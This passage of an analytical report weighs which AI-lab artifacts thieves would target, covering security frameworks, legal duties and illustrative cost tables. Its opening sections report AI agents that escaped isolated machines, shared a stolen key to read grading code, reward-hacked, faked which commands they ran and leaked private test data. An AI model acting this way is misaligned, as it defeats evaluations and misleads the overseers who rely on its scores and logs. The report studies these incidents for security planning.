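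The number of insiders also matters. The insider in RAND's classes is one person, but OpenAI faced about 700 agents that all started on its own machines. They were not equivalent to 700 skilled people, because they duplicated work and sometimes blocked one another. But the message board let them combine discoveries, and what they left behind remained useful after their runs ended. For example, the agents of July 19 used a key that others had obtained days earlier.

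OpenAI's training may have encouraged the behavior. In a training run that contributed to the main model, agents searched more and more often for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training reinforced this. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a software package found an unknown flaw in the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. Training with a weak grader can therefore lead a model to search for graders, much as the calendar task rewarded copying.

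Greater ability makes such thefts easier but not inevitable. Some agents read the message board and refused to take part. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make the models more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Barber and Denain reported that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year. Other companies have the problem too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR said that Anthropic had reported agents escaping their isolated machines to cheat, and that METR itself had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

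### How a leaked grader ruins a test

A rival that steals an environment gains a training tool, but the owner's tests still work because its own model has learned nothing about them. If the owner's model learns how the grader works from a stolen copy, its score no longer measures ability, even if no rival ever sees the code.

A simple formula shows how quickly a score loses its meaning. If a model can honestly solve a share *s* of the tasks and can cheat its way through a share *c* of the rest, then

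**observed score = s + (1 − s) × c**

If one model honestly solves 40 percent of the tasks and another solves 60 percent, and each can cheat on 80 percent of the rest, they score 88 and 92 percent. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 4. If they can cheat on all the rest, both score 100 percent and the test can't distinguish them.

Willison reports that in ExploitGym's original results, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. An agent that knew how to generate the flags could have passed all 898 tasks on OpenAI's version, including those that nobody can solve. This would not have required theft, because the code needed to work out the flags was public.

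The damage from cheating depends on what the test is for. OpenAI uses ExploitGym to judge how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it needs, so cheating would make the model look more dangerous than it is and might lead to unnecessary restrictions. A leaked grader for a test of safe behavior would be worse, because an unsafe model could learn to pass the test and the developer might then release it.

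Agents can also corrupt the records that graders and investigators rely on. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples they saw were small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones.

Leaks can also spoil other people's tests. During the attack, one agent copied a few rows of a private Hugging Face dataset into a public one. Another uploaded an encrypted copy of a private archive of CyberGym, a related hacking benchmark, to a public dataset. Test material that becomes publicly readable can end up in the training data of later models, and their developers may not realize it.

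At $200 to $2,000 per task, replacing a test the size of ExploitGym would cost between $180,000 and $1.8 million, which a large developer can easily afford. But scores on the new test would not be comparable with old scores until the developer ran its earlier models on it. The developer would also have to notice the leak first, which is hard because a rising score looks the same whether the model has improved or learned to cheat.

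### Whether rivals steal environments

The July incident is weak evidence that outside thieves value environments. The agents were trying to pass particular tests on OpenAI's machines, and passing those tests would not help a competitor.

None of the cases above is a confirmed theft of an RL environment by a rival. The code that Li allegedly copied and the data that hackers took from Mercor could have included environments or graders, but no one has confirmed that either did. DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude as a grader would not have given it Anthropic's grading code. Barber and Denain's sources talked about secrecy, models that cheat and quality control. Their article mentions no theft by a competitor, but it was not a search for such thefts, so unreported or less prominent cases may exist.

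Buying is also easier for a rival than stealing, because many sellers offer the same environment to several customers. A developer could buy 5,000 tasks for $1 million to $10 million. An attempt to steal them with a 20 percent chance of success would save it $200,000 to $2 million on average, before counting the cost of the attempt and the risk of a lawsuit.

Exclusive environments are a better target because a rival can't buy them. If an ordinary task costs $1,000 and an exclusive one costs $4,000, a developer that buys the exclusive one must think keeping it from competitors is worth at least $3,000, even if the seller charges more only to make up for lost sales. For 5,000 tasks, that comes to $15 million. This premium is better evidence of commercial value than the July incident, although it measures what developers fear losing rather than what a thief would gain.

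A developer some way behind the leader might gain the most from stolen environments, as with stolen project instructions, because tasks too easy for the leader's model could still train a weaker one. But one startup founder told Barber and Denain that trailing developers often prefer to train on examples of good work because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. These developers might gain more from the saved logs of successful attempts, which SemiAnalysis says developers reuse in later training, than from the environments that produced them.

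## How security frameworks rank what to protect

The published frameworks for AI security don't clearly cover the grading code that OpenAI's agents took in July. Most concern model weights, and several borrow their levels from a scale RAND devised for weights in 2024. A second RAND scale, from 2026, covers algorithmic secrets. The largest developers have written their own policies, and California and the European Union have added legal duties.

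### RAND's two scales

RAND's 2024 scale has five security levels for model weights, WSL1 to WSL5, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies. The study left out training data, source code and model architecture, which RAND considered crucial to a company's security but outside its scope.

RAND concentrated on weights because they combine the computing power, data and methods that went into a model, and because a company can guard a very large file more easily than an idea that an engineer can remember. The second reason would hold even if the methods were worth more than the weights, so the scale's focus on weights is only weak evidence of what a thief would value most.

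In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the matching weight security level (WSL) by default and adds others. A company can still choose different levels for its weights and its secrets. They give the example of a company that aims for WSL4 but only ISL2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after its weights.

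Protecting secrets at a higher level than weights fits the scheme poorly, because a company that wants ISL4 must also adopt the WSL4 measures. The researchers did not set out to rank the two artifacts, but their design never gives secrets the higher level. This makes practical sense because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

The weight levels depend on keeping the weights in few places. WSL1 requires ordinary precautions such as password rules and multifactor authentication. At WSL2 a company stores weights only on servers, not laptops, which rules out whole categories of attack on employees' devices, though a hacked laptop can still expose passwords that lead to the servers. WSL3 adds software that lets staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy. RAND proposed completely isolated networks and limits on outgoing data to defend against the most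 capable states. These measures work less well for methods, which engineers have to read and discuss.

### What each level costs in daily work

The table lists some of the measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add for algorithmic secrets.

| Level | Measures added for secrets | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders on important devices; private AI systems for internal tests | Hardly noticeable |
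| ISL2 | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it; encrypted disks; exit procedures for departing staff | Small, though some colleagues' work becomes off-limits |
| ISL3 | Sensitivity labels; codenamed compartments with their own nondisclosure agreements; behavioral monitoring | No personal devices or removable drives; clear desks; limits on copying and screenshots |
| ISL4 | Networks with no outside connection; two people needed to open the most sensitive material; radio shielding | Remote work only from approved places; travel rules; review of social media posts; a duty to report relationships |
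| ISL5 | Staff with security clearance or an equivalent check; nobody works in two top compartments; separate suppliers for each compartment | No remote work on secrets; tighter travel limits; living quarters on site |

The researchers think most frontier developers may already have many of the lower-level measures. The known cases suggest that a company can have some higher-level measures and still lack a basic one. Google had software to catch files leaving its network, which is an ISL3 measure. But if Linwei Ding's lawyers were right that more than 160,000 people could open many of the documents he took, Google did not meet ISL2's need-to-know rule for those documents.

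Several ISL3 measures would act earlier than the log review that exposed Xuechen Li's alleged copying after 17 days. For example, a company can label files so that the operating system refuses to copy them to the wrong place. It can also lock every outside program it uses to a specific version. A company that had done this with LiteLLM would not have automatically installed the malicious versions that were online for 40 minutes in March.

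The most important measure for secrets is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 researchers know all of a company's methods and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking what they know in a year. The chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent, and any leak could expose everything. If the company divides the methods equally into five compartments of 20 people, each compartment has an 18 percent chance of a leak, so the company would lose 18 percent of its methods on average. Unlike dividing work among contractors, this lowers the expected loss, because fewer people know each part.

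The calculation leaves out how compartments hinder research. A researcher who studies how data choices affect reinforcement learning needs to know about both. At ISL3, that researcher could get permission to enter two compartments. ISL5 forbids anyone from entering two of the most sensitive compartments, so the company would have to reorganize the research or abandon the question.

ISL4 also includes measures that intelligence agencies have long used. A company can plant a false detail in a document so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. It can require employees to take vacations, since a substitute may notice what the usual person has been hiding. Developers would probably find it harder to give up AI coding assistants that run on outside servers, although they could run their own models on machines inside the secure area.

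Much of ISL4 and ISL5 takes a long time to prepare. Shielded buildings and a supply of cleared staff can take years, and a company may need the government's help with both. A developer that waits until its secrets need ISL5 will therefore go without it for years. ISL5 also allows no exceptions when a system fails, so an urgent repair would have to wait for someone with the right clearance to reach the site.

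### What RAND left undecided

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect each company to decide which algorithmic secrets are sensitive, using properties such as size, access and shelf life. They do not rank the secrets by importance, rank the measures within a level or estimate the damage from any theft. They also do not match particular controls to particular kinds of secret. A training recipe may exist as code, as a document and in its developers' memories, so protecting only the code would leave two other ways to get it.

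This is a reasonable limit for a study based on 20 people's judgments, though it leaves the hardest decision to the company. A security team can use the scale to learn what ISL4 involves, but it must judge for itself whether a better way of mixing training data deserves ISL4, and whether the method will be public before the shielded room is ready.

The experts largely agreed on the basics at ISL1 and ISL2, the need for compartments, and the danger from insiders and spies, but they disagreed about physical security. Some participants from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and radio shielding were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence community thought a company could not stop a state without them. Each group may have been judging by the attacks it knew best. If states rarely disclose the attacks these measures guard against, or rarely get caught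 carrying them out, people outside the intelligence agencies would see little evidence of them.

The participants also disagreed about whether a company's secrets are valuable enough to justify the productivity lost to strict security. Supporters of strict measures accepted that they disrupt work, and critics accepted that strong attackers require strong security. The disagreement depends on what the secrets are worth to a thief, so more knowledge of security won't settle it.

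### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2. The policy lists four capabilities that call for stronger protection. For each, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

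| Capability | Anthropic's own plan for security | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly RAND's level 4 |
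| Sabotage by AI systems that a company relies on heavily | Report on the systems' abilities and behavior and on how it monitors them | Internal compartments, code review and monitoring of AI systems |
| Automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up | Ambitious security research; central logs of all critical development work | Roughly RAND's level 4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

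ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, is a standard from earlier versions of the policy. For two of the four capabilities, Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 to the industry but doesn't promise to reach it alone. It argues that a careful developer that stopped to improve its security would fall behind, and the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace. In December the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was at or just below level 3, so the gap between its own security and its recommendation may be large in practice.

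A model reaches the fourth capability if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research doubles the pace of progress. The Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). That short, AI-written summary does not identify which part, so it is not evidence that a model has crossed any particular threshold.

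The policy's table of thresholds covers theft only of weights, not of datasets, RL environments, graders or training methods, and it has no separate rule for checkpoints. The planned logs could still protect some of these. Anthropic wants to record all critical development work and have AI search the records for security threats, including suspicious behavior by employees and AI systems. This monitoring might detect an agent reading grading code it has no reason to open, even if no file leaves the company.

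In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the set of attackers that ASL-3 has to stop, excluding sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state (Anthropic, 2026). The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state. The standard might still cover Ding, whom the judge called disorganized, but it would not cover an engineer recruited and trained by an intelligence service.

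The industry recommendations include another exception, for rivals that have all accepted a credible safety regime. Anthropic thinks these companies need not treat one another as threats to their weights. This suits a policy about catastrophic harm, since a careful rival might use a stolen model no more dangerously than its owner would. But it does not help a company that is worried about losing its commercial lead.

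Anthropic has paid more attention to secrets in its working plans than in its thresholds. In non-binding plans for ASL-3 from October 2024, it listed training techniques and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) among the sensitive material it would restrict by role. It planned to monitor access to "high value IP" as well as weights. It planned stricter controls for weights, including only temporary access for employees, authorization by more than one person, and fake weight files as bait for intruders.

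### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the problem with capability triggers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also link security to what a model can do. These policies change often. Anthropic's went through five versions between February and July 2026, so the details here apply to the versions whose dates are given.

In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them requires stronger security controls. A model reaches "High" in self-improvement if it helps each OpenAI researcher about as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security.

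Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's levels directly. To protect model weights from theft, it recommends level 2 for a model that gives substantial help with chemical or biological weapons, level 3 for one that greatly accelerates AI research, and level 4 for one that could automate that research.

A trigger based on a model's abilities can come too late for anything created before the model. Suppose a researcher discovers a training method in March, the company uses it in a run that ends in September, and tests in October lead to stronger security. A thief could have taken the method at any time since March, and a nearly finished checkpoint for several weeks. OpenAI's rule for the Critical level helps with checkpoints because it applies during development, but it still depends on someone testing the model at the right time. Datasets and graders have no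 capability scores that could set off such a trigger.

The SL5 Task Force, a project working out how AI developers could reach the highest security level, has proposed a different approach, where a company labels each asset by its sensitivity. The company could then give each checkpoint, grader or page of notes suitable protection as soon as it exists. It would still have to guess how valuable a new method will be. It would also have to update the labels, lowering them when a method is published and raising them when an old method proves useful again.

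### Legal duties in California and the European Union

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased model weights against theft and unauthorized changes by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security. "Unreleased" most naturally means not made public, which would include the weights of a model that the company sells access to. A model counts as frontier only if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations.

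As enacted, the law requires developers to report the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A developer that learned a foreign agency had copied its model and was using it without injuring anyone would not have to report the theft under that provision.

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks and for the machines that hold them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and protect unreleased weights throughout the model's life. They also agree to report serious security breaches, including theft of weights, generally within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

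The code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download. This exemption fits the history of Llama and Miqu, whose leaked weights lost most of their value once better weights were free. It fits other artifacts less well, because a model that is no longer worth stealing may still get its efficiency from an unpublished method.

Neither text singles out datasets, RL environments or algorithmic secrets for protection. A developer whose method is stolen must rely mainly on trade secret law, which did not help xAI against OpenAI.

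### What Anthropic reported in August and why it delayed training

The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists weight security among the measures for blocking a misaligned model, alongside isolated test machines and reviews of code changes. The company is therefore planning for possible theft by its own models. However, it acknowledged that its after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters.

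Anthropic also disclosed a security failure at its data-labeling vendors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One of those models was Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. The contractors did not get weights or customer data.

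Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip in April. But the route had already been open for several weeks, so the fast response is little evidence of how well the company detects intruders. The incident may be connected to the Discord group's use of the same model that month, since a member of that group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Either way, the incident would have counted as a success under a rule that protects only weights.

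On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the next generation required better security and alignment than the company had at the time. The main purpose of the delay was to improve "the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. He added that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

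Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The pretraining delay could last longer if the company is dissatisfied with its progress in January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson describes it as a delay to a model's release, but Anthropic paused releases of new frontier models in a separate decision because its misuse filters were not good enough.

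Delaying pretraining is an unusually complete defense for weights, because there is no checkpoint to steal until the run begins. It does much less to protect the methods and data that Anthropic has presumably prepared for the run. A thief would have six more weeks to steal those before Anthropic used them.

A rough calculation shows how much the delay would have to reduce the chance of theft to be worthwhile if Anthropic cared only about its lead. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the lead is 26 weeks, theft of the new weights would eliminate it, and the chance of theft is 30 percent. The expected lead is then 26 × 0.7 = 18.2 weeks. If the delay reduces the lead to 20 weeks, the chance of theft must fall from 30 to 9 percent to keep the expected lead the same (20 × 0.91 = 18.2).

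Six weeks of work would probably not achieve that against a determined state. The delay is easier to justify as a way to prevent harm from a stolen or misaligned model, which is how Amodei presented it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI companies need to slow down enough to develop the technology safely. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

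Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. The announcement is good evidence that Anthropic considered its security inadequate for the next model, since a company gains little by admitting this days after its stock market debut. It is weaker evidence that the security will be adequate in January, because Amodei did not name a security level that Anthropic had to reach.

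### Which artifacts the frameworks leave out

In the table, "not named" means a framework has no specific provision for an artifact. General measures such as access controls may still protect it.

| Artifact | RAND's weight scale | RAND's secrets scale | Anthropic's thresholds | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Covered | Covered through the weight scale | Covered | Covered if unreleased and above the compute threshold | Covered if unreleased |
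| Checkpoints | Covered as weights | Covered through the weight scale | Not named | Probably covered as unreleased weights | Probably covered as unreleased weights |
| The developer's small distilled models | Only if the company considers their weights critical | Same as the weight scale | Depends on their abilities | Probably not covered | Often exempt |
| Training data | Excluded | Methods of choosing and cleaning data, but not the raw data | Not named | Not named | Not named |
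| RL environments and graders | Not named | Unclear | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Algorithmic secrets | Excluded | Covered | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Neither of RAND's two scales clearly covers RL environments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude raw datasets but include techniques and know-how. An environment's tasks are data, but its grader contains know-how about stopping models from cheating, which may have taken months to develop. A company that followed both scales exactly could classify the whole environment as data and give it no special protection.

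Compartments designed for employees also need adjusting for graders. A company can keep a grader's code from most of its staff, but the model in training has to submit work to it thousands of times. The company therefore has to treat the model as an insider that needs the score but must not have access to the code.

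## Which artifact to protect first as capability rises

A security team can follow all of these frameworks and still not know whether to protect weights, methods or graders first. It can look for an answer in the known thefts and leaks, which show what thieves took and what they could do with it.

### Ten cases compared

| Artifact and owner | Thief | Route | What else the thief needed | Shelf life | Evidence |
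|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment process, DuPont | Walter Liew, for Pangang | Retired engineers | A factory and people who had run one | Decades | Jury convicted Liew; prosecutors dropped the charges against Pangang |
| Turbine control code, AMSC | Sinovel | An AMSC engineer | That engineer's help; it already had the turbines | Probably years | Jury convicted Sinovel |
| Chip and data center designs, Google | Linwei Ding | His access as an employee | Chips, money and engineers | Probably years | Jury convicted Ding of theft; judge acquitted him of espionage; appeals pending |
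| Grok source code, xAI | Xuechen Li, allegedly | His access as an employee | A training cluster and staff | Probably months for most methods | Company allegation; judge restrained Li but dismissed the suit against OpenAI |
| Discussions of methods, OpenAI | Unknown hacker | Break-in to the messaging system | Expertise and a training cluster | Unknown | Press report; no known use |
| Llama weights, Meta | Anonymous user | Copies sent to researchers | A laptop and some cheap further training | Four and a half months | Public files and Meta's statement |
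| Miqu weights, Mistral | A customer's employee | Copy sent to the customer | A computer with enough memory | Under three months | Chief executive's confirmation |
| Answers from Claude and GPT | Chinese developers, allegedly | Customer accounts, many of them fraudulent | A model to train, and chips | Until a better model comes out | Company allegations and a US government attribution |
| Contractor data, Mercor | Hackers | Malicious version of a software library | Nothing for extortion; a model to train for other uses | Varies | Mercor confirmed the break-in but not a loss of training material |
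| Grading code, OpenAI | OpenAI's own agents | A key that earlier agents left behind | Nothing | Until OpenAI changes the test | OpenAI's own account |

Outsiders broke in at OpenAI in 2023 and at Mercor. In the other eight cases, the thief started with access the owner had granted, although many distillers allegedly used false identities to get it. This is a good reason to watch employees, customers and AI agents, whatever the artifact. The small number of break-ins doesn't justify worrying less about hackers, because a skilled intruder may leave fewer traces than an employee who uploads files.

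The cases differ most in how much the thief still had to supply. Strangers were running Llama on cheap computers within days, while Liew's customers had DuPont's documents for years without a working factory. How long the artifacts kept their value varies just as widely. The leaked weights needed the least extra work but were among the quickest to lose their value.

Juries have convicted thieves in only three of these cases, two of them from older industries. No case involves the weights of a closed frontier model, and there is no sign that any of the thieves could choose between stealing weights and stealing methods. Thefts of memorized information are rarely discovered, so the case counts reflect the thefts people notice, which may not be the most profitable ones.

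### How AI hacking lowers the cost of an attack

Models have become good at hacking, which also changes how much effort an attack takes. An attacker who breaks in over a network has to find a flaw in the software and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to gain access. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates these skills and finds stronger evidence of a leap in writing exploits than in discovering flaws.

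Epoch combined about 15 hacking tests into one index. Claude Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If that trend continued, other frontier models would reach the same level around November 2026. Restricting one model therefore delays attackers by months at most, unless its competitors are restricted too.

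Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is less clear. In April, twenty-one organizations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262 percent more. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

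AI makes some parts of a break-in much cheaper and others only slightly cheaper. In a hypothetical $1 million operation, a criminal group spends $300,000 on finding flaws, $300,000 on writing exploits, and $400,000 on everything else, such as staying hidden and moving the file. If AI halves the cost of finding flaws and cuts the cost of writing exploits by 90 percent, the total falls to $580,000. Even if both became free, the group would still spend $400,000.

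*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported a significant improvement on simulations of complete, multi-step attacks. The institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, according to Quinn, a journalist at the news site Digit. OpenAI's agents then broke into Hugging Face in July. That is better evidence than any simulation, though the agents relied partly on passwords that users had left exposed.

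As hacking gets easier, the threat to weights probably rises more than the threat to methods. A thief can learn a method in conversation without hacking anything, whereas weights usually sit behind several technical barriers. Hacking skill doesn't make such a large file any quicker to move, however. Methods recorded in chat messages may be an exception, because an AI system can search millions of stolen messages for the few that matter, which once required an expert.

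Defenders get the same tools. According to Epoch, the security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorized attempts to break in) in under three weeks. That helps a company only if it repairs the flaws before someone else finds them.

### Expected gain at three stages

The value of each artifact depends on what the best models can do. At the product stage, a developer sells its best model to anyone who pays. At the harm stage, the model could do serious damage through hacking or biology, so the developer restricts it. At the research stage, models do most AI research.

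Frontier models have probably reached the harm stage for hacking, since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of that risk. It is harder to tell whether they have reached the research stage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems' success on a test of reproducing research results rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 post, estimates that AI had made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on research ideas and computing power. Models have improved since then, so the current speed-up may be larger.

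The next table gives the expected gain, P × U × V × T − C, from stealing each of six artifacts. **All the numbers are illustrative.** The thief is a rival company or a state with a large cluster and spare chips, and it can use half of each artifact's value (U = 0.5). Each cell shows V × T, with V in millions of dollars a month and T in months, followed by the expected gain in millions of dollars. V excludes whatever the thief could get by buying or distilling the model.

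| Artifact | Chance of success (P) | Cost (C), $ million | Product stage | Harm stage | Research stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | 0.1 | 2, later 1 | 4 × 6 → −0.8 | 40 × 4 → 7 | 400 × 3 → 59 |
| Base model checkpoint | 0.1 | 2, later 1 | 3 × 6 → −1.1 | 15 × 4 → 2 | 100 × 3 → 14 |
| Small distilled model | 0.2 | 1, later 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 → −0.8 | 5 × 3 → 1 | 40 × 2 → 7.5 |
| Algorithmic secrets | 0.2 | 2 | 10 × 6 → 4 | 20 × 3 → 4 | 200 × 1.5 → 28 |
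| Expert data and instructions | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 × 4 → 0.1 | 2 × 3 → 0.4 | 4 × 1 → 0.1 |
| RL environments and graders | 0.2 | 1 | 1 × 6 → −0.4 | 5 × 4 → 1 | 30 × 2 → 5 |

For finished weights at the product stage, the calculation is 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 × 6 = 1.2, minus a cost of 2, which gives −0.8. Weights are a poor target at this stage because a rival can buy the model's answers. Methods are the best target because nobody sells them.

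At the harm stage, weights move into first place. In this example, V rises from 4 to 10 because the developer stops selling unrestricted access, and then to 40 because of the model's new abilities. The cost of a break-in also halves because AI does part of the work. Methods become twice as valuable per month but stay secret for half as long, so their expected gain doesn't change.

This change of order is sensitive to the assumptions. Weights overtake methods only if the weights are worth more than $25 million a month to the thief. If methods stayed secret for six months instead of three, they would yield $10 million and still rank first. Methods would also rank first if competitors matched the stolen model in two months instead of four, because the gain from weights would fall to $3 million.

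The speed of catching up therefore matters, and estimates of it differ widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, estimates that the computing power needed to match a given model fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A 90% drop would take about 25 months at the older estimate of threefold a year, 10 months at 16-fold, and less than 7 at 60-fold. These figures count efficiency gains from every source, so they are better evidence of how quickly weights become outdated than of how long a particular method stays secret.

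At the research stage, weights gain the most value to a thief because they can help it discover its own methods. Stolen methods also gain much value, even though they don't stay useful for long. The value of stealing expert data stays near zero in this example because models can write most of it. Environments become worth stealing if developers stop selling the best ones.

The table measures only the thief's profit, so a government concerned about public harm should rank both weights and checkpoints from before safety training higher at the harm stage than the table does.

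### How the thief's chips change the order

The previous table was for a thief with spare chips. The next one compares three thieves, with the other numbers unchanged. The results are again illustrative and in millions of dollars.

| Thief | Target | Share it can use (U) | Product stage | Harm stage | Research stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cluster with chips to spare | Weights | 0.5 | −0.8 | 7 | 59 |
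| | Methods | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 28 |
| Training cluster already fully in use | Weights | 0.2 | −1.5 | 2.2 | 23 |
| | Methods | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 28 |
| Sixteen chips | Weights | 0.02, 0.25, 0.02 | −2.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| | Methods | 0.02 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −0.8 |

A company whose cluster is already busy should prefer stealing methods to stealing weights at every stage, because a better method gets more out of the chips it has, while running a stolen model would take up some of those chips. At the research stage, though, it would gain almost as much from weights, so a small change in the assumptions would reverse that preference.

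A thief with 16 chips can't train a frontier model, so methods are nearly useless to it. It gains most at the harm stage, when a few chips are enough to search important software for flaws. At the research stage, the weights are worth ten times as much per month to a large thief, but a thief with 16 chips can't run enough experiments to benefit.

Chip controls may change what thieves want as well as what they can do. If controls leave a rival with no chips to spare, its gain from stealing weights at the research stage falls from $59 million to $23 million, while its gain from stealing methods stays at $28 million. A government that restricts chips therefore has another reason to help developers guard their methods, but it can't assume the controls protect against a thief who needs only 16 chips.

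### Four answers to what should come first

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner put algorithmic secrets first. He wanted developers to guard them immediately because developers were already inventing the methods for much more powerful models. He thought China would gain little from stealing GPT-4's weights, but that protecting the weights of later models would take years of preparation. He most feared the theft of a model able to automate AI research, because it could let a country far behind catch up at once.

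Another answer bases the order on how much AI speeds up research. Once AI makes research ten times as fast, weights should be secure enough to withstand a state's top-priority operation, and methods should be equally secure soon afterwards. The threshold needs a careful definition because ten times as much research labor would speed up progress by much less than ten times if a shortage of chips still delayed experiments.

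In *Security Forecast* (2025), Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, forecast what would happen instead of ranking the artifacts. The forecast sets separate security levels for weights and methods. A company meets a given level for weights if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing them within two months. For methods, it must stop the attacker from taking more than 1 kilobyte of the 10 most useful kilobytes from the past month.

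Dean expected the leading American developer to be at level 3 for weights and level 2 for methods in December 2026. The forecast for weights looks about right or slightly optimistic, judging by the Financial Times report on OpenAI and Anthropic. No comparable public assessment exists for methods.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, would concentrate on protecting weights. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), he responds to people who think AI developers can't stop sophisticated states from stealing their work, or would slow research too much by trying. He accepts much of that argument for methods but thinks weights are easier to protect, because they are large and hardly anyone needs to handle them directly. He would still protect some methods for a while, and he doesn't think every model needs extreme security.

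### How early the work has to start

Aschenbrenner's case for acting early is strong for both methods and weights, because today's methods may be used in several later models and the facilities that protect weights take years to build.

His June 2024 forecast that developers would leak the key breakthroughs for human-level AI to China within 12 to 24 months seems to have been less successful. There is no public evidence that China stole such a breakthrough, though thefts of methods rarely become public. Brundage notes that DeepSeek's R1 used an approach similar to one OpenAI had demonstrated only a few months earlier. An important idea can therefore spread within months even without a proven theft, which lowers the value of guarding it.

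Dean estimated that raising the security of weights from level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months with top-priority government help. Even if that effort began now, it would finish in December 2027. At a security workshop in November 2024, 15 of 27 people polled doubted that a government could secure an entire frontier project to level 5 in under six months, even with a budget of more than $100 billion.

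Dean's dates for methods are inconsistent. In his tables, the leading American developer reaches level 5 in December 2027, but he writes in the text that it would reach that level in 2028, after another three to six months of work. The later date fits his argument better because he expects methods to be harder to protect than weights.

If a company waited until AI sped up research tenfold to begin either project, it would be too late. That threshold is more useful as a deadline for finishing both. The company can work on them at the same time, introducing need-to-know rules for methods while it waits for secure buildings.

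### What security costs in research speed

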